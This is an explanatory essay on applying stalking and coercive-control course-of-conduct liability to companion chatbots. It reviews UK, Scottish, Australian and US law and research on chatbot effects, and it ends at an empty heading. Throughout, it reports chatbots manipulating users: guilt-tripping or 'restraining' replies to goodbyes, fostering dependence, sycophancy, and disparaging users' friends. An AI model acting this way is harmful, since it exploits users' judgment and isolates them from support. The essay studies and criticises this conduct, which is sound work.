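# Could course-of-conduct liability work for manipulative conversational AI products?

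## What is course-of-conduct liability, and why consider it for chatbots?

Course-of-conduct liability is legal responsibility for a linked series of acts, even where no single act would be unlawful. For example, standing on a pavement, posting a letter or telephoning a former acquaintance may each be lawful, but a man who does these things to the same woman for two months may well be committing the crime of stalking. England and Wales, and later Scotland, extended this reasoning to abuse between partners. The question is whether lawmakers could extend it again to companies that offer chatbots, since a chatbot's influence on a user may build up over weeks of conversation. No known law imposes exactly this duty, so any account of it must draw on related laws and on proposals.

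An invented example shows the problem. Nadia, 26 and new in her city, installs a companion chatbot (a product designed to simulate a continuing personal relationship) and names it Theo. In week one, when she types goodnight, it replies that evenings with her are the best part of the day. In week two, she mentions a birthday dinner, and it replies, "hope they actually listen to you this time". In week three, after two days away from the app, she finds a notification that reads, "I was starting to think you'd forgotten me." In week four, she wonders about taking a break from the app, and the reply is sympathetic but includes a request for ten more minutes first. In week five, her friend Priya makes fun of the app, and the chatbot comments that people who have never been lonely find it hard to understand. In week six, Nadia is choosing between a Saturday with Priya and a night in when a message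 reminds her how tired she has been after seeing people, and she stays in. By then she has said goodbye on forty evenings, and on thirty-one of them the reply gave her a reason to keep chatting.

### Judging incidents and judging a pattern

A reviewer who judges incidents checks each of the six messages separately against rules, such as those against threats or encouraging self-harm. None of the messages breaks a rule, and any of them could have come from an affectionate friend. A reviewer who judges the pattern reads the messages together and asks whether they push in the same direction and what has happened to Nadia in the meantime. In law, a course of conduct is two or more acts judged together as one wrong.

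Course-of-conduct liability does more than add up small harms, because earlier acts can change what a later one means. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crime in England and Wales, warns its lawyers in its guidance *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* that conduct "might seem innocent" when one incident is viewed in isolation. The guidance uses a test from police training. In most couples, one person sometimes decides for both, but in an abusive relationship the dominant partner's decisions can become rules, with consequences for the other partner if they break them. "Are you really wearing that?" is a remark in most relationships, but that history makes it an order in an abusive one.

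Looking at the whole record can also clear the accused. Nadia and the chatbot may have exchanged three thousand messages. If the chatbot urged her to ring her sister or go to the dinner in a few hundred of them, then the six quoted above are a selective sample. The count of goodbyes, thirty-one out of forty, is better evidence of a pattern than any of the quotations.

### From stalking to coercive control

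Laws of this kind are fairly recent. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, and the case drew wide public attention in the United States. California passed the first anti-stalking law the next year, and 47 more states had followed by October 1993, according to *Project To Develop a Model Anti-Stalking Code for States* (1993), which Congress ordered from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. Police surveyed for the project described stalkers who followed victims, sent unwanted letters, made innocuous phone calls and repeatedly appeared at victims' workplaces. Many such acts are legal on their own, and officers without a stalking law had to use offences like trespass, which didn't fit the conduct well.

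Many states had listed the acts their stalking laws forbade. The model code's drafters considered doing the same, but chose to ban a "course of conduct" because some courts treat a list in a statute as complete, so a stalker could avoid liability by doing something not on it. The same reasoning applies easily to software that words its output differently each time.

The UK Parliament passed the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* after several high-profile stalking cases had exposed the inadequacy of the existing law, according to Card and Molloy (2016) in *Protection from harassment or stalking*.

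Stalking laws were better suited to a man who kept pursuing his victim than to one who still lived with the victim. Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker, wrote about the second situation. His 2007 book *Coercive Control* described a sustained pattern of isolating, monitoring, degrading or regulating a person in a way that takes away their freedom of action. The pattern often includes physical assaults, many of them minor and frequent. Stark saw the loss of liberty as the central injury, and argued that a legal system that waits for a serious assault will mostly miss it. He called that approach the "violent incident model".

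The best evidence that the model failed comes from police records. The review article *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) describes how Marianne Hester and a colleague followed domestic-abuse cases through the police and courts in Northumberland, in northern England. More than 96% of the calls to police led to no conviction or punishment. Many of the men were repeat offenders, but officers treated every complaint as a new matter, and a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Official statistics also undercounted repeated abuse. When other researchers lifted a cap of six on the crimes that the national crime survey counted, they found that violence against women had been rising since 2009, and that the rise came from repeated attacks on the same women.

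England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in December 2015. The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* (2021) records that the offence was meant to close "a gap in the law" around patterns of behaviour, and that it was hoped to move police and courts beyond what Stark calls the violent incident model. Scotland passed a broader offence in 2018. Stark's 2007 book was one basis for the English offence, and the review article discloses its authors' interest in the policies it discusses. It also reports that some critics feared police would lose the little progress they had made on ordinary assaults if they turned from incidents to patterns, and from injuries to something as intangible as control. A chatbot regulator could make the mistake these critics feared by studying six-week trends and missing a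 single message that encourages someone to kill themselves.

The 1997 Act's focus on patterns also did not ensure that police and prosecutors looked for them. Well over a decade after it came into force, they conceded that they still needed to get better at identifying patterns instead of looking at incidents in isolation. They did so in the CPS's *Action on Stalking and Harassment*, which announced a protocol to replace one from 2014.

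The human rights barrister Susie Alegre made the link to chatbots early. In *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*, Alegre (2024) called the boom in companion products "more akin to corporate coercive control" than to a cure for loneliness. Her examples include a chatbot that told Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who later took his own life, to stay loyal to it and ignore other women's romantic interest. The opinion essay draws on lawsuits and press reports to show a resemblance between companion chatbots and coercive control. Alegre favours a ban on AI designed to replace human emotional relationships, which is much less targeted than a rule about patterns of conduct.

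The resemblance is also partial. The British government defines coercive behaviour in terms of assault, threats, humiliation and intimidation, and nothing like that happened in Nadia's six weeks. Her case is closer to its definition of controlling behaviour, which covers making a person subordinate or dependent by, among other things, isolating them from sources of support. But that definition refers to acts "designed to" have this result, and it is not obvious who designed such acts in Nadia's case.

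### A crime, a lawsuit or a regulator's duty

Course-of-conduct liability could be criminal, civil or both. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and the court punishes, while in a civil case the injured person sues for money or for an order that the conduct stop. Under the 1997 Act, the same course of conduct can lead to a fine or imprisonment and also entitle the victim to damages for anxiety and financial loss.

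The remaining form is a duty enforced by a regulator, which neither the 1997 Act nor the coercive-control offence contains. Those laws prohibit a person from doing something, whereas a pattern-based duty would require a company to prevent, detect and stop a pattern of conduct, rather than ban particular outputs. A regulator could enforce it before anyone complained, which matters when the people affected may not think of themselves as victims. The regulator could look for two kinds of pattern. A single-user pattern is repeated manipulative conduct towards one identified person, such as Nadia. A product-wide pattern is the same conduct recurring across many users because of how the product is built. Nadia could perhaps prove the first from her own chat history, but she has no way of knowing whether the app answers everyone's goodbyes the same way.

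All three forms are under discussion for chatbots, but not in versions that depend on a pattern of conduct. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots and violence against women and girls under the law of England and Wales, proposes a crime of dangerously deploying a chatbot, a new right for individuals to sue chatbot services, and an independent online safety commission. The proposed crime depends on the danger of the product and the company's failure to take all reasonable steps against it. England and Wales had adopted none of these recommendations when the study appeared in March 2026.

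### Developer, deployer and user

The duty would fall on the deployer, the company that offers a chatbot to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying model. (The EU AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly.) The developer is the company that trained the model. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but often they are separate. The company behind Nadia's app might rent its model from a developer that knows nothing about her, while choosing for itself the chatbot's personality, what it remembers and when it sends notifications. The main reason to start with the deployer is that those choices shape what happens over six weeks.

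The division is not always so clear. McGlynn and colleagues describe "character cards", small files that define a chatbot's personality. A user can write a card on one site and share it through a forum. A stranger can then run it on a third company's service with a fourth company's model, so responsibility is spread across all of them.

The question here concerns users like Nadia, who are affected by the chatbot's own conduct. It does not cover a user who asks a chatbot to help him find out where his former girlfriend works and when she leaves the building. McGlynn and colleagues call his case chatbot-enabled abuse and distinguish it from chatbot-driven abuse, in which the harmful conduct comes from the chatbot without particular prompting. Prosecutors can already charge him as a stalker under existing law, and the issue for the company is whether it assisted him. In Nadia's case there is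 no human abuser to assist, so if the company is not liable for the pattern of conduct, nobody is.

### Why transfer the idea, and why hesitate

The case for applying course-of-conduct liability to chatbots is that their harm may build up over many messages. If companion chatbots do loosen people's ties to friends and make it hard to leave, as some research and several lawsuits suggest, they are unlikely to do it in one message, so even strict rules about single outputs will miss it. McGlynn and colleagues explain that safety filters, particularly those of smaller companion companies, tend to score messages one at a time against predefined categories. Every message can fall below the threshold while the conversation as a whole does clear harm. They also point to Replika, a large companion app, whose maker has written that one of its safety methods "worked reasonably well in short contexts"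 but makes no such claim about long ones. Such a filter starts afresh each time, as the Northumberland police did. However, McGlynn and colleagues worked from public documents and had no access to companies' internal systems, so some deployers may already check whole conversations without advertising it.

The first doubt is about purpose, because stalking and coercive-control offences have a mental element, meaning what a defendant must have intended, known or ought to have known. A chatbot has no legal personality, so nobody can prosecute or sue it, and McGlynn and colleagues think that asking what it intended or knew is at odds with how such a machine works. The natural reply is to look at the company. Somebody there may have tuned Theo to lengthen sessions, seen that wistful goodbyes did so, and kept them. But nobody may have chosen the goodbyes. Training on users' approval can produce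 behaviour that no employee asked for or noticed, and McGlynn and colleagues accept that chatbots sometimes cause harm in ways their designers did not fully foresee. Liability would then have to rest on what the company should have realised. Harassment law accepts that kind of fault in people, through a reasonable-person test, which judges conduct by what an ordinary person with the same information would have realised. It is unclear how well the test works on a company with millions of conversations on its servers, most of which no human has read.

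The other reason for doubt is that the user chooses the contact. A stalker's victim wants it to stop, whereas Nadia installed the app, came back every evening and could have deleted it in a few seconds. The CPS tells prosecutors that apparent consent to a controlling partner may be a way of coping with the abuse. That guidance helps less here, because people cope in this way out of fear of what the partner will do, and Nadia has nothing to fear from Theo. She may simply like the company, and preferring a quiet evening with an app to a party does not make an adult a victim.

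Still, people who choose to start a conversation with a chatbot do not choose every effect it later has on them. The key question is whether the messages were manipulative, meaning that they influenced the user by bypassing or exploiting her judgment instead of informing it. We can't tell from Nadia's transcript alone. It would help to know whether she had wanted to see less of Priya before she installed the app, and whether anyone at the company had ever looked at how the app responds when people try to say goodnight.

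## How do stalking and coercive-control laws define and prove a pattern?

The prosecution must prove every element of a criminal offence beyond reasonable doubt. For a pattern offence, the elements usually include a minimum number of acts, a connection between them and a state of mind. Some laws also require a relationship between the accused and the victim, or harm to the victim.

The table compares five laws. Two apply in England and Wales. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 has included stalking offences since 2012, and section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime. The other three are the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018, section 54D of the Crimes Act in the Australian state of New South Wales, and the US federal stalking statute, section 2261A of Title 18 of the US Code.

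| Law | Number of acts | Link between acts | Relationship | Mental element | Proof of actual harm? | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 Act, harassment and basic stalking (sections 2 and 2A) | At least two occasions | Together they amount to harassment or stalking | None | Knew or ought to have known that it was harassment | Usually alarm or distress | Preventing crime; legal authority; reasonable conduct |
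| 1997 Act, serious stalking (section 4A) | At least two occasions | Together they amount to stalking | None | Knew or ought to have known that it would have this effect | Yes: fear of violence at least twice, or serious alarm or distress that disrupts daily life | Preventing crime; legal authority; protecting people or property |
| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 76 | Repeated or continuous | Together they are controlling or coercive | Partners, ex-partners, relatives, co-parents | Knew or ought to have known that it would have a serious effect | Yes, on the same test as section 4A | Belief in acting for the victim's good, if the behaviour was reasonable and caused no fear of violence |
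| Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 | At least two occasions | A course of abusive behaviour | Partners and ex-partners | Intent to harm, or recklessness | No, if a reasonable person would think harm likely | Reasonable behaviour |
| New South Wales, section 54D | Repeated or continuous | A course of abusive behaviour | Intimate partners, past or present | Intent to coerce or control | No, if a reasonable person would think fear or serious disruption likely | Reasonable conduct |
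| US federal law, section 2261A(2) | Two or more | Continuity of purpose | None | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate | No, if the conduct would be expected to cause substantial distress | None in the statute |

The 1997 Act does not fully define harassment, but says that it includes alarming people or causing them distress. Stalking is harassment through acts associated with stalking, such as following someone, loitering or monitoring their email. 9 Park Place's *Stalking* (2012), a note from a barristers' chambers, points out that this additional element makes stalking harder to prove than harassment, and that a court not satisfied of it can convict of harassment instead. The statute lists these acts only as examples, which avoids the problem that worried the drafters of the American model code. Serious stalking also requires an effect on the victim, and its maximum sentence is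 ten years rather than a matter of months.

### When separate acts form one course

The minimum number is easy to reach. Conduct includes speech, so two phone calls may be enough, even if they come very close together. In *Kelly v DPP* (2002), the High Court upheld a harassment conviction for three calls made in about five minutes, although the woman listened to all three messages in one sitting. If a stalker gets a friend to make the second call, the Act treats that call as the stalker's own.

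Proving a link between the acts is harder. In *Lau v DPP* (2000), a man had slapped his girlfriend and, about four months later, threatened her new boyfriend. Magistrates convicted him of harassment, but the High Court quashed the conviction because too little connected the two incidents. The judges reasoned that the fewer the incidents and the wider the gap between them, the less likely they are to form a course of conduct. But the court said that incidents a year apart could still qualify if, for example, someone repeated a threat every year on the victim's birthday, because the date would connect them.

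In *R v Curtis* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction for putting a partner in fear of violence, which the prosecution had based on six incidents over nine months. It did so because the trial judge had not told the jury that the conduct had to amount to harassment, meaning that it had to be oppressive and bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. The court saw the incidents as spontaneous outbursts in a volatile relationship, with aggression on both sides and long affectionate spells between them. A year later, in *R v Widdows*, the same court doubted that harassment law was normally suitable for incidents within a long and mostly affectionate relationship that both people wanted to continue.

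Curtis therefore adds to Lau the point that acts may be connected, as when the same two people keep having the same row, without amounting to a wrong when a court considers them together. Harassment law was a poor fit for victims who stayed, because abusive relationships often have affectionate spells too. Section 76 suits these victims better, since a prosecutor has to show repeated controlling or coercive behaviour, and a happy fortnight in the middle doesn't by itself defeat the charge. Nadia's case about her six weeks with the companion chatbot would look weak under Curtis and Widdows, because nearly all the messages were friendly and she wanted them to continue.

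Some statutes specify how the acts must be linked. US federal law defines a course of conduct as two or more acts "evidencing a continuity of purpose", meaning that the acts point to a single aim. The Australian state of Victoria now uses similar wording. The Victorian Law Reform Commission examined the state's stalking law after Celeste Manno was murdered in 2020 by a man who had stalked her for over a year. She had gone to the police several times and obtained a court order against him. According to the commission's *Case Study Stalking*, the statute did not clearly define a course of conduct, which made it difficult to tell when stalking had become a crime. Since 26 April 2026, the definition has covered conduct that occurs more than once or is protracted, if it shows a continuity of purpose.

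Victoria's courts already applied this principle, so the amendment mainly makes the law easier for police and victims to find and use. But the reference to protracted conduct does set Victoria apart from England. If a man sits outside a woman's house for nine hours, an English prosecutor may have to find a second occasion or divide up the first, while in Victoria the length of the episode can be enough. A single all-night conversation with a chatbot would also raise the question of whether one long episode is enough.

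The rules so far concern repeated conduct towards one person. The 1997 Act also covers conduct towards several people, under a provision that Parliament added in 2005 amid campaigns of intimidation by animal-rights activists. One occasion for each victim is then enough, but the defendant must intend to persuade somebody to do something they have no obligation to do, or not to do something they are entitled to do. For example, if an activist sends one frightening letter to each of twenty laboratory workers to make them resign, a court can treat the letters as one course of conduct. Of the five laws, this provision comes closest to covering a product-wide pattern, though it requires both harassment and an intention to persuade.

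### Who the defendant is and what they knew

Stalking laws apply even to strangers, while coercive-control offences require a relationship. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* originally covered family members and former partners only if they lived with the victim. Parliament has since dropped that condition, so a man who keeps controlling his former wife's money and movements after she moves out can now commit the offence. The New South Wales offence covers intimate relationships whether or not they are sexual.

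The UK government does not want to extend the coercive-control offence beyond close relationships. Ortega (2026), in *UK government responds to petition about Scientology delivered to 10 Downing Street*, published an account by campaigners who had asked for an inquiry into the Church of Scientology. They had complained that a life coach, religious minister or employer could use the tactics of a controlling husband without committing the offence. The government accepted that coercive behaviour can occur outside close relationships, but replied that extending the offence would "reduce its clarity" and could harm victims of domestic abuse. The campaigners were unconvinced because they wanted to change where the offence applies, not which behaviour it covers. Still, the government's worry has some merit. Many employers regulate people's time and many religions regulate their diet, so a court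 would need another way to separate control from ordinary authority.

The laws differ a good deal in the state of mind they require. Scotland accepts either intent or recklessness, which roughly means disregarding an obvious risk of harm. New South Wales is the strictest. Its prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the course of conduct to coerce or control the other person, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*, a guide for judges. US federal law also requires intent, and since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Constitution has required at least recklessness where a prosecution rests on threatening words.

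The English laws require less. It is enough that the defendant ought to have known, judged by what a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would have thought. This wording protects a man who sends flowers to a colleague without knowing that she has asked their manager to keep him away from her. Once the manager tells him, the next bouquet may count against him. But the test makes no allowance for poor judgment. In *R v Colohan* (2001), a man with schizophrenia had written threatening letters to his member of parliament. The Court of Appeal refused to ask how the letters would have seemed to a reasonable person with schizophrenia, partly because the Act would then fail to protect the people who most needed it.

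### How prosecutors build the proof

Proving a pattern often starts with the victim's own notes. Safer Derbyshire's *Stalking and harassment*, advice from a local safety partnership in England, tells people to copy every message with its date and time. It also recommends that they log each incident and how it made them feel, and sign every entry with the date and time. Investigators can check this record against phone data, camera footage and earlier calls to the police, then arrange everything in a chronology. If they suspect the basic stalking offence, they can also ask a magistrate for a warrant to search the suspect's home, a power introduced with the stalking offences in 2012.

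A chronology shows that there were many incidents, and the order of events can also prove several elements at once. Suppose a man sends his former girlfriend sixty messages in five weeks. On 3 March she texts him to stop. On 10 March he turns up at her gym, where they had never been together, and on 12 March she cancels her membership. The gym's entry records prove one of the incidents. Her text shows that he had reason to know she would find the visit distressing. The cancellation is evidence of the visit's effect, as is the fact that the friend who used to train with her on Tuesdays now goes alone. None of these items would persuade a court on its own, and each would be weaker evidence if the events had happened in a different order.

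Both sides will want the full exchange of messages. Prosecutors need it to show that a short text was the fortieth that day, or that it referred to an earlier threat. The defence may find invitations and affectionate replies in it, like those that mattered in Curtis. Selected screenshots can be challenged on the ground that someone chose the worst messages, which is one reason to take the messages from the phone itself.

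Evidence that a victim's life changed usually comes from other people. Under CPS guidance, a substantial effect on someone's daily activities can include a change in how they socialise, a new route to work, different working hours or worsening health. Friends can describe invitations the victim stopped accepting, an employer has attendance records, and a doctor may have notes from before and after the change. These witnesses need not have seen the defendant do anything. But people also change jobs or drop friends for their own reasons, so the prosecution has to show that the defendant's behaviour caused the change.

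A pattern is hardest to prove when it consists of hundreds of small incidents that nobody wrote down. A woman who has lived under a man's rules for six years may be sure that he checked her phone every night but unable to describe any particular night. In New South Wales, prosecutors must set out the kinds of behaviour and the period, but they don't have to give the details of each incident that a separate charge would need, and the jury need only be sure of the course of conduct as a whole. This helps victims of long abuse but makes the defence harder, because an accused person cannot offer an alibi for an incident with no specified date.

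### Harm to the victim or likely harm

The most important choice in drafting these laws is whether the prosecution must prove that the conduct affected the victim, or only that a reasonable person would expect it to cause harm. Section 76 requires proof of an effect. The behaviour must either make the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or cause serious alarm or distress that has a substantial adverse effect on their daily life. The distress can build up over time and need not be tied to particular occasions. A woman who never feared violence can still show that a year of criticism and monitoring distressed her so much that she stopped seeing her sister.

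In Scotland, the test is whether "a reasonable person would consider the course of behaviour to be likely to cause" the partner physical or psychological harm, which includes fear, alarm and distress. Prosecutors may bring evidence that the partner suffered, but a conviction does not depend on it. Under the Scottish Act, behaviour is also abusive if it is likely to have effects such as making the partner dependent or subordinate, isolating them from friends, or controlling their day-to-day activities. Astor Legal's *New Coercive Control Laws in NSW*, a law firm's guide, describes a similar rule in New South Wales, where a reasonable person must consider the conduct likely to cause fear of violence or a serious impact on the victim's ordinary activities.

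Requiring an effect keeps the criminal law out of cases where nobody came to harm, and gives the court something firmer to rely on than its own view of how couples ought to behave. But it also makes the outcome depend on how the victim reacted. Two men could behave identically, and only the one whose partner broke down would be guilty. The trial may also turn into an examination of the victim. In its review of the coercive-control offence, the Home Office found that some researchers considered "serious effect" a high threshold and evidence of it difficult to collect, and had suggested a change along Scottish lines. The Home Office did not endorse this because there was little evidence on what such a change would do.

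A reasonable-person test can take account of the particular victim. The Scottish test asks whether harm to this partner was likely, rather than harm to an average one, so remarks about food might meet it only if the partner has had an eating disorder. The history of the relationship is therefore relevant even when the victim's reaction is not. The test also gives the court more room to disagree with the victim, because it could find harm likely even if she says she was perfectly happy. People will differ over whether such a finding protects her or overrules her own judgment.

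England and Wales now seem to be moving the same way on stalking. In 2022 the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a stalking charity, formally complained about how the police handled stalking cases, and the government later commissioned the barrister Richard Wright KC to review the law. Under the terms of reference in the Home Office's *Stalking legislation review* (2025), Wright was to consider whether the law could clearly separate stalking from harassment and deal with stalking that relies on new technology. He finished in March 2026, according to a minister's written answer, UK Parliament's *Stalking* (2026).

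The government published the review and its response on 26 November 2026. The Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026) reports Wright's finding that the present law can confuse people and often makes it too hard to tell stalking and harassment apart. The government plans to replace the two stalking offences in the 1997 Act with one that focuses on the perpetrator's behaviour instead of the victim's response. Prosecution can be harder, it says, when victims do not show fear or do not know that someone is stalking them. The parents of Alice Ruggles, whose former boyfriend stalked and killed her, welcomed the protection for "stoic victims" like their daughter. They added that victims would no longer have to admit how frightened they were, an admission that can give the stalker more power over them.

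None of this is law yet. Hits Radio's *Stalking to be made an offence in biggest law shake-up since 2012* reported that victims would no longer need to show fear or distress, but in its announcement the Home Office promised only "consideration" of a reasonable-person test, and legislation when parliamentary time allows.

The mental element will matter as much as the test for harm. Scotland, New South Wales and the US federal government do not require proof of actual harm, but they do require intent or, in Scotland, at least recklessness. English courts can convict someone who merely ought to have known, but for the more serious offences prosecutors must prove the effect on the victim. If Parliament dropped the need to prove that effect and kept "ought to know", a person could be guilty of stalking without meaning harm, noticing a risk of it or causing any. That would be hard to justify for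 an offence that can carry ten years in prison, but much easier to justify for a regulator's order to change a product.

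## What do conversational AI products do to users over many conversations?

Researchers know a good deal about how chatbots reply to a single message but much less about how weeks of conversation affect a user. In tests, chatbots often behave manipulatively. People who use them heavily tend to be lonelier and to spend less time with others, but it is unclear which causes which. Some studies have also found benefits. No known study has counted the manipulative messages that ordinary users receive over months and then checked how those users are doing.

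### Replies to a goodbye

Some of the most direct evidence of manipulation comes from moments when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each app, starting afresh each time, and two of them classified the 1,200 replies by hand. The study therefore measured single replies after a few minutes of conversation.

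On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons at the time. One app isn't enough to prove that the business model makes the difference, but Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them.

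The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

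| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed afterwards | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implying that the chatbot will suffer | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
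| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Acting out physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

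All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, and none did so by making it more enjoyable. Hints made people curious, while the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, many out of politeness. This comes close to manipulation in the sense used here, because the replies changed what people did without giving them a better reason to do it. But the largest effect was about 80 extra seconds in a single conversation.

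The last column matters to a regulator because market pressure might drive out the crudest tactics and leave the most effective one in place. People resented the needy and coercive replies, so a company that used them might lose customers. The hint kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so a chatbot evidently does not need a long relationship with someone to delay their exit. The experiment could not show whether the hint becomes less effective with repeated use, or works better on someone who has become attached to the chatbot.

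### Tests of general-purpose models

Companion apps are a small part of the market, and many people use general-purpose chatbots for company. Researchers use benchmarks (standard sets of tests) to compare the underlying models. An early benchmark, *DarkBench* (2025) by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, used 660 prompts to test 14 models for "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own interests. On average, 48% of the models' replies showed the pattern that the prompt was meant to elicit. The figure was 77% for "user retention", which included trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user, and 13% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). DarkBench scored only one reply to each prompt, and companies have since replaced all the models it tested, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

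*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on whole conversations of up to six turns. One language model played a teenage or adult user and another judged the transcript. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the helpful behaviour being tested 69% of the time but avoided the harmful behaviour 53% of the time. They did worse on emotional dependence, avoiding the harmful behaviour in 35% of conversations.

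One of these conversations resembles Nadia's fifth week, when her chatbot commented on Priya. A simulated user complained that her sister had answered her worries about work with unwanted advice. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

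These rates do not show how often real users meet such behaviour, because the simulated user had instructions to push the model towards failure. Some of the criteria also look very strict. Only 1.7% of conversations passed the test for not inviting the user to continue or come back, so that test may be catching ordinary courtesies as well as manipulation. The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same pressure. On the harms to social relationships, the best model avoided the bad behaviour 83% of the time and the worst 17%, so a deployer that rents a model can choose one that does better.

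Judging whole conversations also catches behavior that checking only the last reply would miss. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user weigh a job offer, then gave in to pressure and told the user to turn it down, then went back to discussing the trade-offs. But a six-turn conversation takes only a few minutes, and the benchmark scores the model's behavior without a human user, so it doesn't measure effects on people.

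People often fail to notice manipulation as it happens. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to be manipulative in some turns. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80% flagged none of those turns. Without any warning, participants followed 72% of the slanted recommendations. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%, even though people who received them flagged no more turns than anyone else. This study too covered whole conversations rather than weeks of use. The results suggest that a regulator relying on user complaints would hear about only a small part of the problem.

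### Studies lasting weeks or months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first large trials to follow chatbot users over time, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

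These assignments had small, mixed effects. After controlling for time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Over the four weeks, participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

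The trial's most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot, so Nadia is not typical of them.

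In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a later trial that tested the chatbot's manner directly. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

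The early appeal of the warm versions faded, but users' attachment grew. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People in all the groups felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

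Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that a design choice can increase attachment over several weeks. Whether that counts as manipulation is less clear. Warmth is not in itself manipulative, and being sorry to lose a chatbot at the end of a study falls well short of harm. Still, regulators should take an interest when people like a product less but miss it more.

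*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of that link. But the survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show that chatbot use came first. The data would fit equally well if people used chatbots more because their friends had moved away. Nearly two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out. Of those who remained, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so many users do manage to leave.

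Other research has found that AI companions help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who were not given one. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such control group. In another study, daily texting with a person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

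Individual accounts can be hard to classify as benefit or harm. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults in relationships with AI companions. One woman said hers made her feel more stable and nudged her to take her medication. A man who had relied on medication for anxiety said his companion helped him manage stress, and he stopped both the medication and therapy. He may have recovered, or he may have given up treatment he needed. A rule that treated every sign of growing reliance as harm would misclassify the woman's case and possibly the man's.

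### Records of real conversations

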